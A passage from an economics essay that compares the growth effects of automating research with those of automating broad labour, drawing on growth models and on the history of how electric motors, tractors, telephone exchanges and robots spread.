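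The gains from research also come late. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit ten years from now is worth about half as much as the same benefit today. Together, this delay and the cost of laboratories would eliminate the fourfold advantage and reduce a tenfold advantage to a factor of about two and a half.

### Who gets the benefits

Economists have also directly estimated the return on an additional dollar of research. The social return includes the benefits to everyone, not just the investor. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the social return on civilian public research at 140% to 210%. At their preferred estimate of 171%, each dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to the country's output every year for as long as the government maintains that capital. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office estimates a return of 12.4% on public infrastructure.

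Private research seems to have a lower social return. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimate of 55% from a panel of American firms. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers used a different method to calculate a return of 67% for public and private research together. To check whether these numbers agree, Fieldhouse and Mertens took their own estimate of 171% for civilian public research, assumed that military research returns nothing, and calculated that private research would have to return 56% for the average to be 67%.

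The gap probably exists because governments spend a larger share of their research money on basic research, which other people can use in many ways. Basic research makes up 34% of federal spending on civilian R&D, but only 6% of private research spending.

Fieldhouse and Mertens discount future output at 7% and assume that research capital loses 16% of its value each year. On those assumptions, a dollar of civilian public research produces about $7.40 of output over time, and the 67% return implies about $2.90 for a dollar of research in general. A dollar of wages for ordinary work produces roughly a dollar of output if employers pay workers what they add. The direct estimates therefore also suggest that an extra dollar produces more in research than in ordinary work, by a factor of about three, compared with the fourfold advantage. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social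 Returns to Innovation*, likewise conclude that the benefits are many times the cost, even on conservative assumptions.

The estimate for research in general is less certain than the one for public research. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, calls the economy-wide approach a compelling thought experiment but wants to see it checked against data. Fieldhouse and Mertens have done this for public research, but the precision of their result depends a lot on the large budget changes of the late 1950s and early 1960s. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave a wider range of 150% to 300%.

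High social returns also weaken another of Erdil and Barnett's arguments. They note that America spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and that capital deepening has contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D. They take this match as support for their estimate. But if companies invest too little in research because others get much of the benefit, research's small share of growth partly reflects how little companies spend on it. We therefore can't conclude from the match that more research would be worth less than more capital.

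Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that large spillovers might explain the low spending. They add that researchers may duplicate one another's work, which would make additional research less valuable than average. Their main reply is that research still can't explain most TFP growth. That may be true, but research could explain a minority of past growth and still be the best use of additional money.

### Benefits that output leaves out

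Some of the most valuable results of research barely affect output. A treatment that gives retired people five more healthy years adds little to what businesses produce, and might even add to pension costs. Medical research has also become less productive when measured by years of life saved. Bloom and colleagues calculate that each published cancer trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but only slightly more than one in 2006. Those years are still a benefit that the growth figures above leave out.

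Readers raised this objection when Erdil and Barnett's essay appeared. One asked Barnett whether curing all disease and ending ageing wouldn't be worth more to him than higher output. Barnett replied that the essay makes the narrower claim that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. He added that he doesn't consider technological progress less important than other sources of value. He thinks progress depends on much more than explicit R&D, because people also need infrastructure, tools and supporting workers to run experiments and apply the results.

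The reply makes the claim clearer, but it doesn't answer someone who cares more about a longer life than a larger economy. The point about infrastructure is sound, since a new vaccine does little good without factories and nurses, but they can't prevent the disease until someone has developed the vaccine.

National power is another benefit that output measures poorly. One critic of the essay thought that research could be strategically more important even if broad automation produced more growth. Barnett's definition of value leaves this question out.

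Another reader argued that the historical record understates what AI could do in research, because it reflects the limits of human researchers. A scientist takes nearly three decades to raise and train, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and can think hard for only several hours a day. But clerks and nurses also need training and sleep, so removing such limits would make ordinary work more productive too. The objection is stronger if AI has ideas that no number of human researchers would have had, because an elasticity estimated from human research can't be used to estimate the value of those ideas.

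## How would growth differ if production or research were automated first?

Estimates of how much research has contributed to growth come from economies in which people did most of the research and production, so economists use growth models to work out what would happen if machines took over one or the other. Trammell and Korinek (2023) compare many such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper revised in September 2025. They conclude that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone would more likely have a moderate effect, but it could also have an even more explosive one than automating production.

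Production here means making all the goods and services people buy, from bread to haircuts, and the machines that help make them.

### Machines that make machines

A farmer with one driver gains little from a second tractor. In today's economy, extra machines are worth less and less unless there are more people to work with them, or technology makes each person's work go further. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. Output would then be *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share δ (delta) of the machines wears out each year, then:

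growth rate = *s* × *A* − δ

Suppose people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, the economy grows by 20% × ⅓ − 5%, or about 2% a year. If each unit yields a whole unit of output, the economy grows by 15% a year.

| Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | Growth if people invest 20% | Growth if people invest 40% |
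|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0% | 5% |
| 3 years | about 2% | about 8% |
| 1 year | 15% | 35% |
| 6 months | 35% | 75% |

Growth therefore depends on how quickly a machine earns enough to pay for a copy of itself. If robots could do everything but took three years to earn back their cost, the economy would grow at about the usual pace of rich countries. But better technology would raise *A*, and growth with it. If *A* started at a third and rose by 2% a year, growth would climb from 2% to 15% in about 55 years. Trammell and Korinek show that people wouldn't normally cut their saving fast enough to stop this acceleration.

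A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. They then model an economy in which resources slow growth and have an output elasticity of 5%. With automated production, each percentage point of TFP growth leads to 20 points of output growth in the long run, compared with about 1.5 points without automation, when capital's output elasticity is about a third. If nothing could replace scarce resources, growth would eventually be limited to the rate at which people found better ways to use them.

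Machine production might also be automated before haircuts or childcare. Suppose the stock of machines grew by 15% a year, but people still had to help produce what consumers buy. If each 1% increase in machines raised the output of consumer goods and services by a third of a percent, consumption would grow by about 5% a year. But this result depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and people being exactly 1. If it were lower, the amount of work people could do would limit consumption, however many machines there were.

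If machines automated all production, workers' share of total income would fall towards zero, though Trammell and Korinek can't say whether wages would rise or fall. If machines automated only research, workers would probably keep a substantial share.

### More researchers, same factories

If people still do the production, output per person can rise only through better technology. The return to research is estimated at 0.3 for the whole American economy, so if research input grows by 30% a year, TFP grows by about 9% a year in the long run (0.3 × 30%).

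Growth would rise gradually. If TFP growth starts at 1% and doubling the number of researchers initially doubles the pace of discovery, growth takes about seven years to reach 4.5%. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that doubling their number raises the pace by only about 40%, it takes about 14 years, even if the long-run growth rate is the same. Trammell and Korinek note that the data behind the 0.3 figure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

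The 9% also depends on research input continuing to grow by 30% a year, and it's not obvious what would pay for that. If chips stopped getting cheaper, a country would have to raise its spending on automated research by 30% a year. If it started at 2% of output and its economy grew by 9% a year, research would use up all its output after about 22 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore assume that in the long run the number of AI researchers grows only as fast as the economy that builds them. Under that assumption, automating all research raises long-run TFP growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the return to research is a third and the population grows by 1% a year.

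Before that limit applied, growth could be much faster. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity of the chips has been doubling about every ten months. Spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2% of American output, so it could rise a lot. But a 100-fold increase in research input would eventually make productivity only about four times as high as it would otherwise be (100^0.3 ≈ 4).

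Trammell and Korinek call this case ambiguous because the return to research might be very different once machines do the work. The average ability of researchers may have fallen as more people joined the field, whereas an AI company can copy its best system. A study that removes the effect of falling ability puts the return at about 0.6, which would raise long-run TFP growth in the example above to 1.5%. Companies can also build larger AI systems instead of more of them, and a large system might combine ideas that no single person could hold in mind. For AI software and computer chips, most estimates of the return are near or above 1. If such research drove progress in general, growth could become explosive even though people still did the production. In these models, "explosive" means that the growth rate keeps rising and output would become infinite at a definite date. In practice, something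 outside the model would eventually stop it.

In other models, automating research does less for growth. A company pays for an invention because it expects to profit from it until someone invents something better. If AI made inventions arrive ever faster, each one would earn money for a shorter time, and companies would have less reason to pay for the next. In one such model, automating part of research lowers growth. This reasoning applies better to companies that sell inventions to consumers than to an AI company that uses its discoveries to cut its own training costs.

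Research in general, like the training of AI models, may need data that only everyday use can produce. If so, research could not get very far ahead of the economy.

### How many researchers can work at once

Most growth models assume that technology can advance as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can shorten this process. A good enough simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the available tools limit how many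 researchers can usefully work at once.

If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, a growth explosion comes later, and if they improve much more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. The usual evidence for an explosion is that software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, but this isn't enough to show that one would happen.

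AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies also share biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied the question, so his argument is a good reason to doubt the models' dates, but not to expect any particular delay.

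Even a temporary burst of research might have permanent effects. Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would lead sooner to machines that can automate production, and those machines could sustain fast growth after the burst ended. In that case, automating research first would matter mainly because it would speed up the automation of production.

### When machines do both

Automating both creates a longer feedback loop. Research improves technology, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines, some of which do research. If machines do all the research, and people's and machines' contributions to output have an elasticity of substitution of 1, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth is:

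return to research > 1 − output elasticity of capital

| Output elasticity of capital | Return to research needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 0.33 (about today's level) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 (full automation, with a 5% share for natural resources) | 0.05 |

Automated research doesn't have to be as productive when machines take over more of production. With a return of 0.3, for example, it isn't enough by itself, but it is once machines account for more than 70% of production in this sense.

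Faster research would also make growth accelerate sooner after machines took over production. In the example above, *A* rose by 2% a year, and growth took 55 years to climb from 2% to 15%. If automated research raised *A* by 9% a year instead, the same climb would take about 13 years.

A single return for the whole economy hides large differences between fields, so Davidson and colleagues, in their April 2026 NBER paper, treat fields such as AI algorithms and computer hardware as separate sectors. Growth becomes explosive if feedback between sectors and from higher output together outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

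Automating research in several sectors together can make growth explode even when automating it in just one would not. As a simplified example, suppose that better software and better chips both increase the amount of AI labour, and that AI does the same share of the research in each field. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises research input by that share of 1%. Growth explodes if the share multiplied by the sum of the two fields' returns to research is greater than 1. If the return is 1 for software and 5 for chips, AI has to do just over a sixth of the research (about 17%).

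*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article by the same economists in World Commerce Review, gives a similar result from the full model: automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. The same reasoning helps explain why, in their simulation, 5% automation elsewhere was enough once AI did all the software research. In the simplified example, software would contribute 1 and chips 5% of 5, or 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Growth would still explode if the return for software were only 0.8.

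These thresholds are low mainly because chips have improved so much relative to the number of people working on them. Trammell and Korinek warn that this calculation leaves out any help the chip industry got from discoveries in other industries. If that help was important, the return of 5 is too high, and so are the predictions based on it. With a return of 2, the threshold in the simplified example would double to a third.

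GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, links spending on compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and the resulting output to further investment. Its authors include Erdil and Barnett, so their case for broad automation is compatible with very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek report that GATE and the model behind *AI 2027* both predict that AI could do nearly all R&D within several years and that rapid economic growth would follow, but they note that both models contain speculative elements.

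### Why a few human tasks could matter so much

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) forecast much slower growth, although machines gradually take over both production and research in their model too. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3, so the tasks that people still do become bottlenecks, which they call "weak links".

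To see how strong this effect is, imagine an economy in which people do all the tasks at first, and machines then take over some of them and perform those without limit:

| Share of tasks that machines take over | Output if the other workers stay where they are | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
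| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

Unlimited output in 90% of tasks makes this economy at most 27 times as rich. That gain depends on people moving to the remaining 10% of tasks, and the growth rate depends on how long the whole process takes.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the elasticity between tasks is low. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two other studies that put it at 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms can also replace people with machines within a task. Trends in computing also suggest a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that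 share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to measure how much past growth came from automation. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings almost no gain at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people do.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines contributed about 1.3 percentage points a year, and that everything else, including workers getting better at their own tasks, contributed about −0.1. Machines received 35% of income, so they must have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people did (1.3 ÷ 0.35).

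If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people had improved at their actual rates, 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and the remaining tasks would have held back output. Research still contributed to more than the other 13% of growth, because someone had to invent the better machines. Most of this growth required both research and automation, so it is hard to use the past to rank one above the other.

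The 87% is also much less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. In their January 2026 version, they found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. In the March version, which gives the 87%, they still warn that the numbers may change.

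### Slow acceleration or explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth accelerates, because automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. But growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The January version of their paper reports the effect on output instead, which is only 4% higher after 20 years, and 19% higher after 40, than it would be without the acceleration.

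In Jones and Tonetti's second scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where TFP grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060. The explosion happens in their model when machines take over the last human tasks, because no weak links are left.

These models differ from the explosive ones because they assume that people will keep some essential tasks for decades, and that no amount of other work can make up for those tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's case of fully automated production, people have no such tasks. In the simplified example with software and chips, people keep most of the research, but enough AI labour can make up for their slowness.

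The low elasticity wouldn't prevent fast growth if automation were fast. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that people have automated about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year since 1950. At that pace, automating 90% of the remaining tasks would take about 135 years. If output rose 27-fold over that time, as in the table above, it would grow by about 2.5% a year. If the same change took 20 years, growth would average about 18% a year, provided firms could build enough machines in time. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

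The pace of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity, but it is the most weakly supported part of Jones and Tonetti's forecast. They infer it from decades in which no machine could learn many different jobs. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by a pseudonymous critic called Bayesian Investor who attended a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The critic predicts at least 30% instead, expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes. That is also a guess, but we can't rule it out from the history of tools like tractors and spreadsheets, which couldn't learn new jobs.

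Weak links affect research as well as production. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) notes that computers can invert matrices (a routine calculation with tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks. If the figures in the table also held for research, an AI that could do unlimited amounts of 90% of the work could increase research input up to 27-fold, as long as all the researchers moved to the remaining 10%. With a return to research of 0.3, that would eventually make productivity about 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise be. For AI software, with a return of 1, the same increase would make the software up to 27 times as efficient.

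## How did earlier automation spread across sectors and tasks?

Growth forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines take over new tasks, and the best evidence on this comes from older machines whose spread we can follow over decades. Most of these machines spread first to a few users whose work suited them, and other users followed ten to sixty years later. The delays had different causes, some of which apply to AI much more than others.

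### Electric motors

An American factory in 1880 usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. The whole network turned all day, even if only one machine was working. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electric motors replaced this system.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. By 1889, electric motors supplied about 0.25% of the power for factory machinery, and printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of those motors by capacity. Clothing and textile makers also started early. Electric motors were cleaner, steadier in speed and easier to control than steam engines, and these industries needed all three qualities. Small workshops had a further reason to switch because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, but steam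 stayed cheaper in large plants for years.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factories' capacity for driving machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The economist Paul David drew attention to this slow start in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He compares computers with electric motors and notes that the motors took two decades after 1899 to reach half of factory capacity.

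At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one or two big motors and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. A later arrangement, in which each motor drove a small group of machines, typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this lowered total costs by less than 1%.

Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under the shafts, run cranes overhead, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901, manufacturers estimated that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those estimates help explain why one locomotive maker said he would have bought the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

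Individual motors became the usual way to drive factory machines only in the 1920s. Toolmakers first had to redesign their lathes and presses, and electric utilities had to grow large enough to supply cheap power. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so new factories often adopted the motors first, and some old ones kept their ceiling shafts into the 1960s.

Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards, and Devine credits electricity with part of the improvement. Electricity may not have had the same effect elsewhere. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity gain from electric power.

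### Tractors

An electric motor could turn almost any factory machine, but early tractors couldn't do most of the work on a corn farm. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) shows that this limitation determined which farmers bought tractors first.

The first tractor to be a big commercial success was Ford's 1917 Fordson, which made up three quarters of American tractor sales by the early 1920s. It could pull existing ploughs, harrows and grain harvesters, but it sat too low to pass over rows of growing corn without destroying them. According to a 1922 study, tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for wheat and similar grains, but only 38% for row crops such as corn.

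A tractor that could do 38% of the work was still worth very little to a corn farmer, because the remaining operations required four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm. A farmer who bought a tractor would have had to feed almost as many horses as before. In 1922, only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had one.

International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which stood higher and had adjustable wheels. Executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, but the company's president kept it going with special funds. Ford didn't try to build a general-purpose tractor at the time.

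Gross tracked tractor adoption in about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland under wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up. Counties that grew mostly hay and little wheat or corn followed in the 1940s.

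The result held when Gross allowed for farm size, debts, interest rates and several other possible causes. Lack of credit is also an unlikely explanation, since about 80% of Midwestern farms owned cars before 1930 and only 25% owned tractors. Olmstead, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describes a long period when farms used both tractors and horses, mainly because early tractors couldn't do some farm work.

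Farms in the cotton-growing South were slow to mechanise, mainly because no machine could pick cotton well. Landowners needed many workers at harvest and secured them with year-round contracts. With those workers already there, a landowner saved little by ploughing with a tractor. In the states where sharecroppers did the farming, fewer than 5% of farms had a tractor in 1940. Cotton farmers in Texas and Oklahoma could hire migrants for the harvest alone, and they mechanised ploughing and planting much earlier.

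The same thing can happen in an office. If a company has to keep a salaried employee for one task that a machine can't do, it saves little by automating the employee's other tasks unless it can give that person more work. A research laboratory with a long list of untried ideas would find more work for the employee more easily than a small firm that needs only one bookkeeper.

### Telephone exchanges

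In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to connect telephone calls. The task seems easy to automate, because an operator does the same simple thing hundreds of times an hour. But AT&T, which ran most of the American network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) investigated why this took nearly 90 years in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

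AT&T had few of the usual reasons to delay automation. It was rich, knew the technology well and made its own equipment. Operators were over half of its workforce in the 1920s, so it had a lot to gain from automating. But it had built the rest of the business around them. Operators timed calls for billing, helped confused customers and handled emergencies. Automation required new handsets, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings. It also required a new kind of telephone number, because callers in big cities used to ask for an exchange by name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers on the dial.

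Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can make automation unprofitable. Each of a firm's activities consists of its own task and one task that all the activities share, such as connecting calls. Leaving out the price of the machines and some details about the firm's size, each activity costs:

cost = 1 − ½α × (how many of the two tasks machines do) − β (if both tasks use the same method)

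Here α (alpha) is the saving from using machines for both tasks, and β (beta, unrelated to the β in the research formula) is the benefit of the two tasks fitting together. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. If people do both tasks, the activity costs 0.8. If a machine takes over only the shared task, the cost rises to 0.85, even though the machine is cheaper at that task. If machines do both, the cost falls to 0.5. The firm should therefore change everything or nothing, and it may do nothing for a long time if changing everything is expensive.

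Thirty years passed before AT&T began to automate switching, partly because early machines were no better than operators. The rollout took another 59 years for a different reason. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town of 2,000 subscribers has about two million and a city of 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators found large networks very hard to manage, and automatic switching saved far more there than in small towns.

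| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Unlike AT&T, a few independent companies automated small rural exchanges first, because they had trouble staffing them around the clock.

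AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly may have slowed its automation, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this was the main reason for the delay, because the regulators' rules tended to reward spending on equipment. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, it took 64 and 79 years to get from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one.

When a smaller city changed over to dial service, its telephone companies' operating staff fell by nearly half, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a separate study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work had expanded. But the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later.

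### Machines that first served their makers

If AI companies automate their own work first, steam power offers a precedent. From 1712, Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of British coal mines. They burned so much coal that they were hard to run profitably anywhere else. The engines let miners dig deeper for coal, which could then fuel more engines.

This loop was useful but slow. Steam engines did little except pump water for roughly 70 years, until James Watt made them much more efficient and then, in the 1780s, adapted them to turn wheels in mills. Steam took more than a century and a half to become a general source of power. The engines helped supply fuel, but people still had to work out how to improve them. An AI system that does AI research would also supply the improvements, so the coal mine is a poor guide to how fast a software loop might run.

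Electric drive spread beyond the companies that made it much sooner. The first factory to use group drive on a large scale was probably General Electric's own plant in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors served about 40 workshops by 1892. The next year, one of the company's salesmen offered a similar system to a textile mill in South Carolina, and the mill's owners accepted, although it was the most expensive bid. General Electric had good reason to share the method because it made its money by selling motors.

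The first electronic computers served soldiers and scientists. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and physicists used it for early work on the hydrogen bomb. Businesses followed within ten years. By 1951, the British catering company J. Lyons was using a computer to value its bakery's output, and in 1954 General Electric ran a payroll on one in Kentucky. Scientific and commercial work both involved a lot of arithmetic, and a programmable machine could switch between them without being rebuilt.

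These cases give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. A technology can begin with its makers or with research, but electricity and computing soon spread further because the same machines were useful to many other people and their makers wanted to sell them. Steam engines stayed in the mines longer because they had to be adapted before mill owners could use them. By this reasoning, a model good only at AI research might remain inside its company for some time, while one that can also do accounting would soon have customers, unless its owner valued secrecy more than the revenue.

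### Routine tasks and car factories

Computers then spread through offices in many industries at once, but they took over only some kinds of task. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard explanation in 2003. A programmer can automate a task only by writing down the rules for it, so computers replaced people in routine work such as bookkeeping, and helped people with work that requires judgement or persuasion. Banks, steelworks and hospitals all had bookkeepers, so automating a narrow set of tasks affected a broad range of industries.

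Some of the dispute about AI is therefore a matter of definition. Suppose AI takes over programming in every industry within a year and does little else. It would have automated much of AI research, but also much of the software work at banks and insurers, and if surveyed, employers in every industry would report using it.

Office computers also required a lot of reorganisation. When the American tax authority began to process returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed inventory software and suppliers who would print the codes. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) concluded in *General Purpose Technologies* that electricity had been adopted more broadly than information technology, although they considered information technology the more revolutionary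 technology. The need for reorganisation may be one reason for its narrower adoption.

Industrial robots have stayed more concentrated than any of these machines. General Motors installed the first one in 1961 to handle hot metal parts. About half a century later, when the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the effects of robots on American workers, car makers still had nearly two fifths of the robots. A car factory makes the same weld thousands of times and can deliver each part to the same spot, but most other employers can't arrange their work around a machine this way.

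Robots are therefore the clearest example of automation that began with a narrow range of uses and stayed there. Their price fell a great deal over those decades, but a cheaper robot still can't help a nurse if it can't cope with a cluttered room. If AI systems turned out to need the quick, automatic scoring that much of AI research provides, their use could stay similarly concentrated.

### How new technologies move between places and workers

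The best-known cases might be unusually slow, since historians have more to explain when an invention takes 90 years to catch on. Studies of many technologies reduce this bias, and they also find long delays. Atkin et al. (2014) cite work by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Even within the United States, more than ten years passed before half of the major iron and steel firms had adopted by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines, two important improvements in steelmaking.

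The 45-year average combines old inventions with new ones, and poor countries with rich ones. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster, so a present-day invention would probably take less time than the average.

In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) studied more recent inventions by searching patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases connected with new technologies, then tracking the jobs that mentioned them. Two places in the United States, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. The working-paper version, by Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, found that hiring then spread slowly to other places, over about 50 years.

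The technologies spread between kinds of workers more quickly. Average pay in jobs using a new technology fell by 15% within about a decade, according to ITIF's (2021) summary of a 2021 draft. The average fell because the technologies spread from a few highly skilled occupations to less skilled, lower-paid ones, not because employers cut wages.

This sequence fits the research-first view fairly well, since AI researchers are among the most highly skilled and highly paid workers. But the study measures who works with a technology, including the people who develop and install it. Employers who mention machine learning in a job advertisement usually want someone to build or use such a system, so the advertisement is little evidence of whose tasks the system will take over.

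### What made some users early

The early users of electric motors and tractors had work that the machines could already do well, often with equipment they already owned. This seems to have mattered more than price. Corn farmers would have gained little from a cheaper Fordson tractor because they would still have needed their horses.

The amount of work also mattered. AT&T automated the task that employed most of its people, starting in the cities with the most calls. The role of wages is less clear. In its own records, AT&T gave rising pay and a shortage of operators as reasons to automate, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women had jobs automated sooner. That weakens the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's accounting that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, at least as a guide to which places change first.

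Technologies that required little reorganisation spread fastest. American farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly wherever a variety suited the local climate, because they could plant it much like any other seed. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, without major changes to how doctors worked. Motors and automatic telephone exchanges needed years of rebuilding before they brought benefits.

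AI research does well by the first of these standards, because much of it consists of code and computer experiments that suit current models. Ordinary work has the advantage on volume, since there is much more of it. It is less clear which has the advantage on reorganisation. An AI company controls its own software and can change its procedures without asking customers to learn anything, but its tasks depend on each other. A change to the training data can affect the tests, the computing budget and the plans of several teams, much as a change in switching affected AT&T's billing and telephone numbers.

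Feigenbaum and Gross mention AI as a possible example, citing an argument that companies had adopted it quickly for separate tasks, such as detecting fraudulent payments, and more slowly for innovation and drug discovery, where one change affects many others. They last revised their paper in July 2023, so this is no longer a good description of AI. But the reason they give could still apply to research, and it would make automating all of research harder than automating individual tasks.

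### Why AI may spread differently

A farmer had to buy a tractor and a telephone company had to rewire each exchange, but an AI company can make a new model available to millions of customers on the same day. Old machinery is also less of an obstacle. Factory owners kept their shafts and belts because they had already paid for them, while a firm that rents AI by the month can change suppliers easily. But the firm may still have old record systems that are as hard to replace as the shafts and belts were, and the supplier needs enough chips to serve everyone who wants the new model at once.

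AI also gains new uses faster than earlier machines did. The Farmall tractor came eight years after the Fordson, and it too could only work on farms. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers varied freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Modern AI models learn from examples, so they can do some tasks whose rules nobody could write down. We therefore can no longer use the boundary that Autor, Levy and Murnane drew in 2003 to tell which office jobs are safe from automation.

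Unlike a factory motor, AI might do some of the reorganisation itself. An AI agent can rewrite old software, convert records to a new format and draft instructions for staff. This could remove much of the kind of delay AT&T had with its own systems. It would do less to shorten delays from outside a company, such as AT&T's wait for regulators to approve new prices and for customers to learn to dial. People may also take longer to trust a system that makes occasional, unpredictable mistakes than they took to trust a telephone switch.

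The most important difference between tractors and AI is that a tractor could not help design its successor. International Harvester's engineers took about six years to develop the Farmall. If AI could do such work in weeks, the wait between automating one task and the next might almost disappear, so automating research first could quickly lead to automating everything else.

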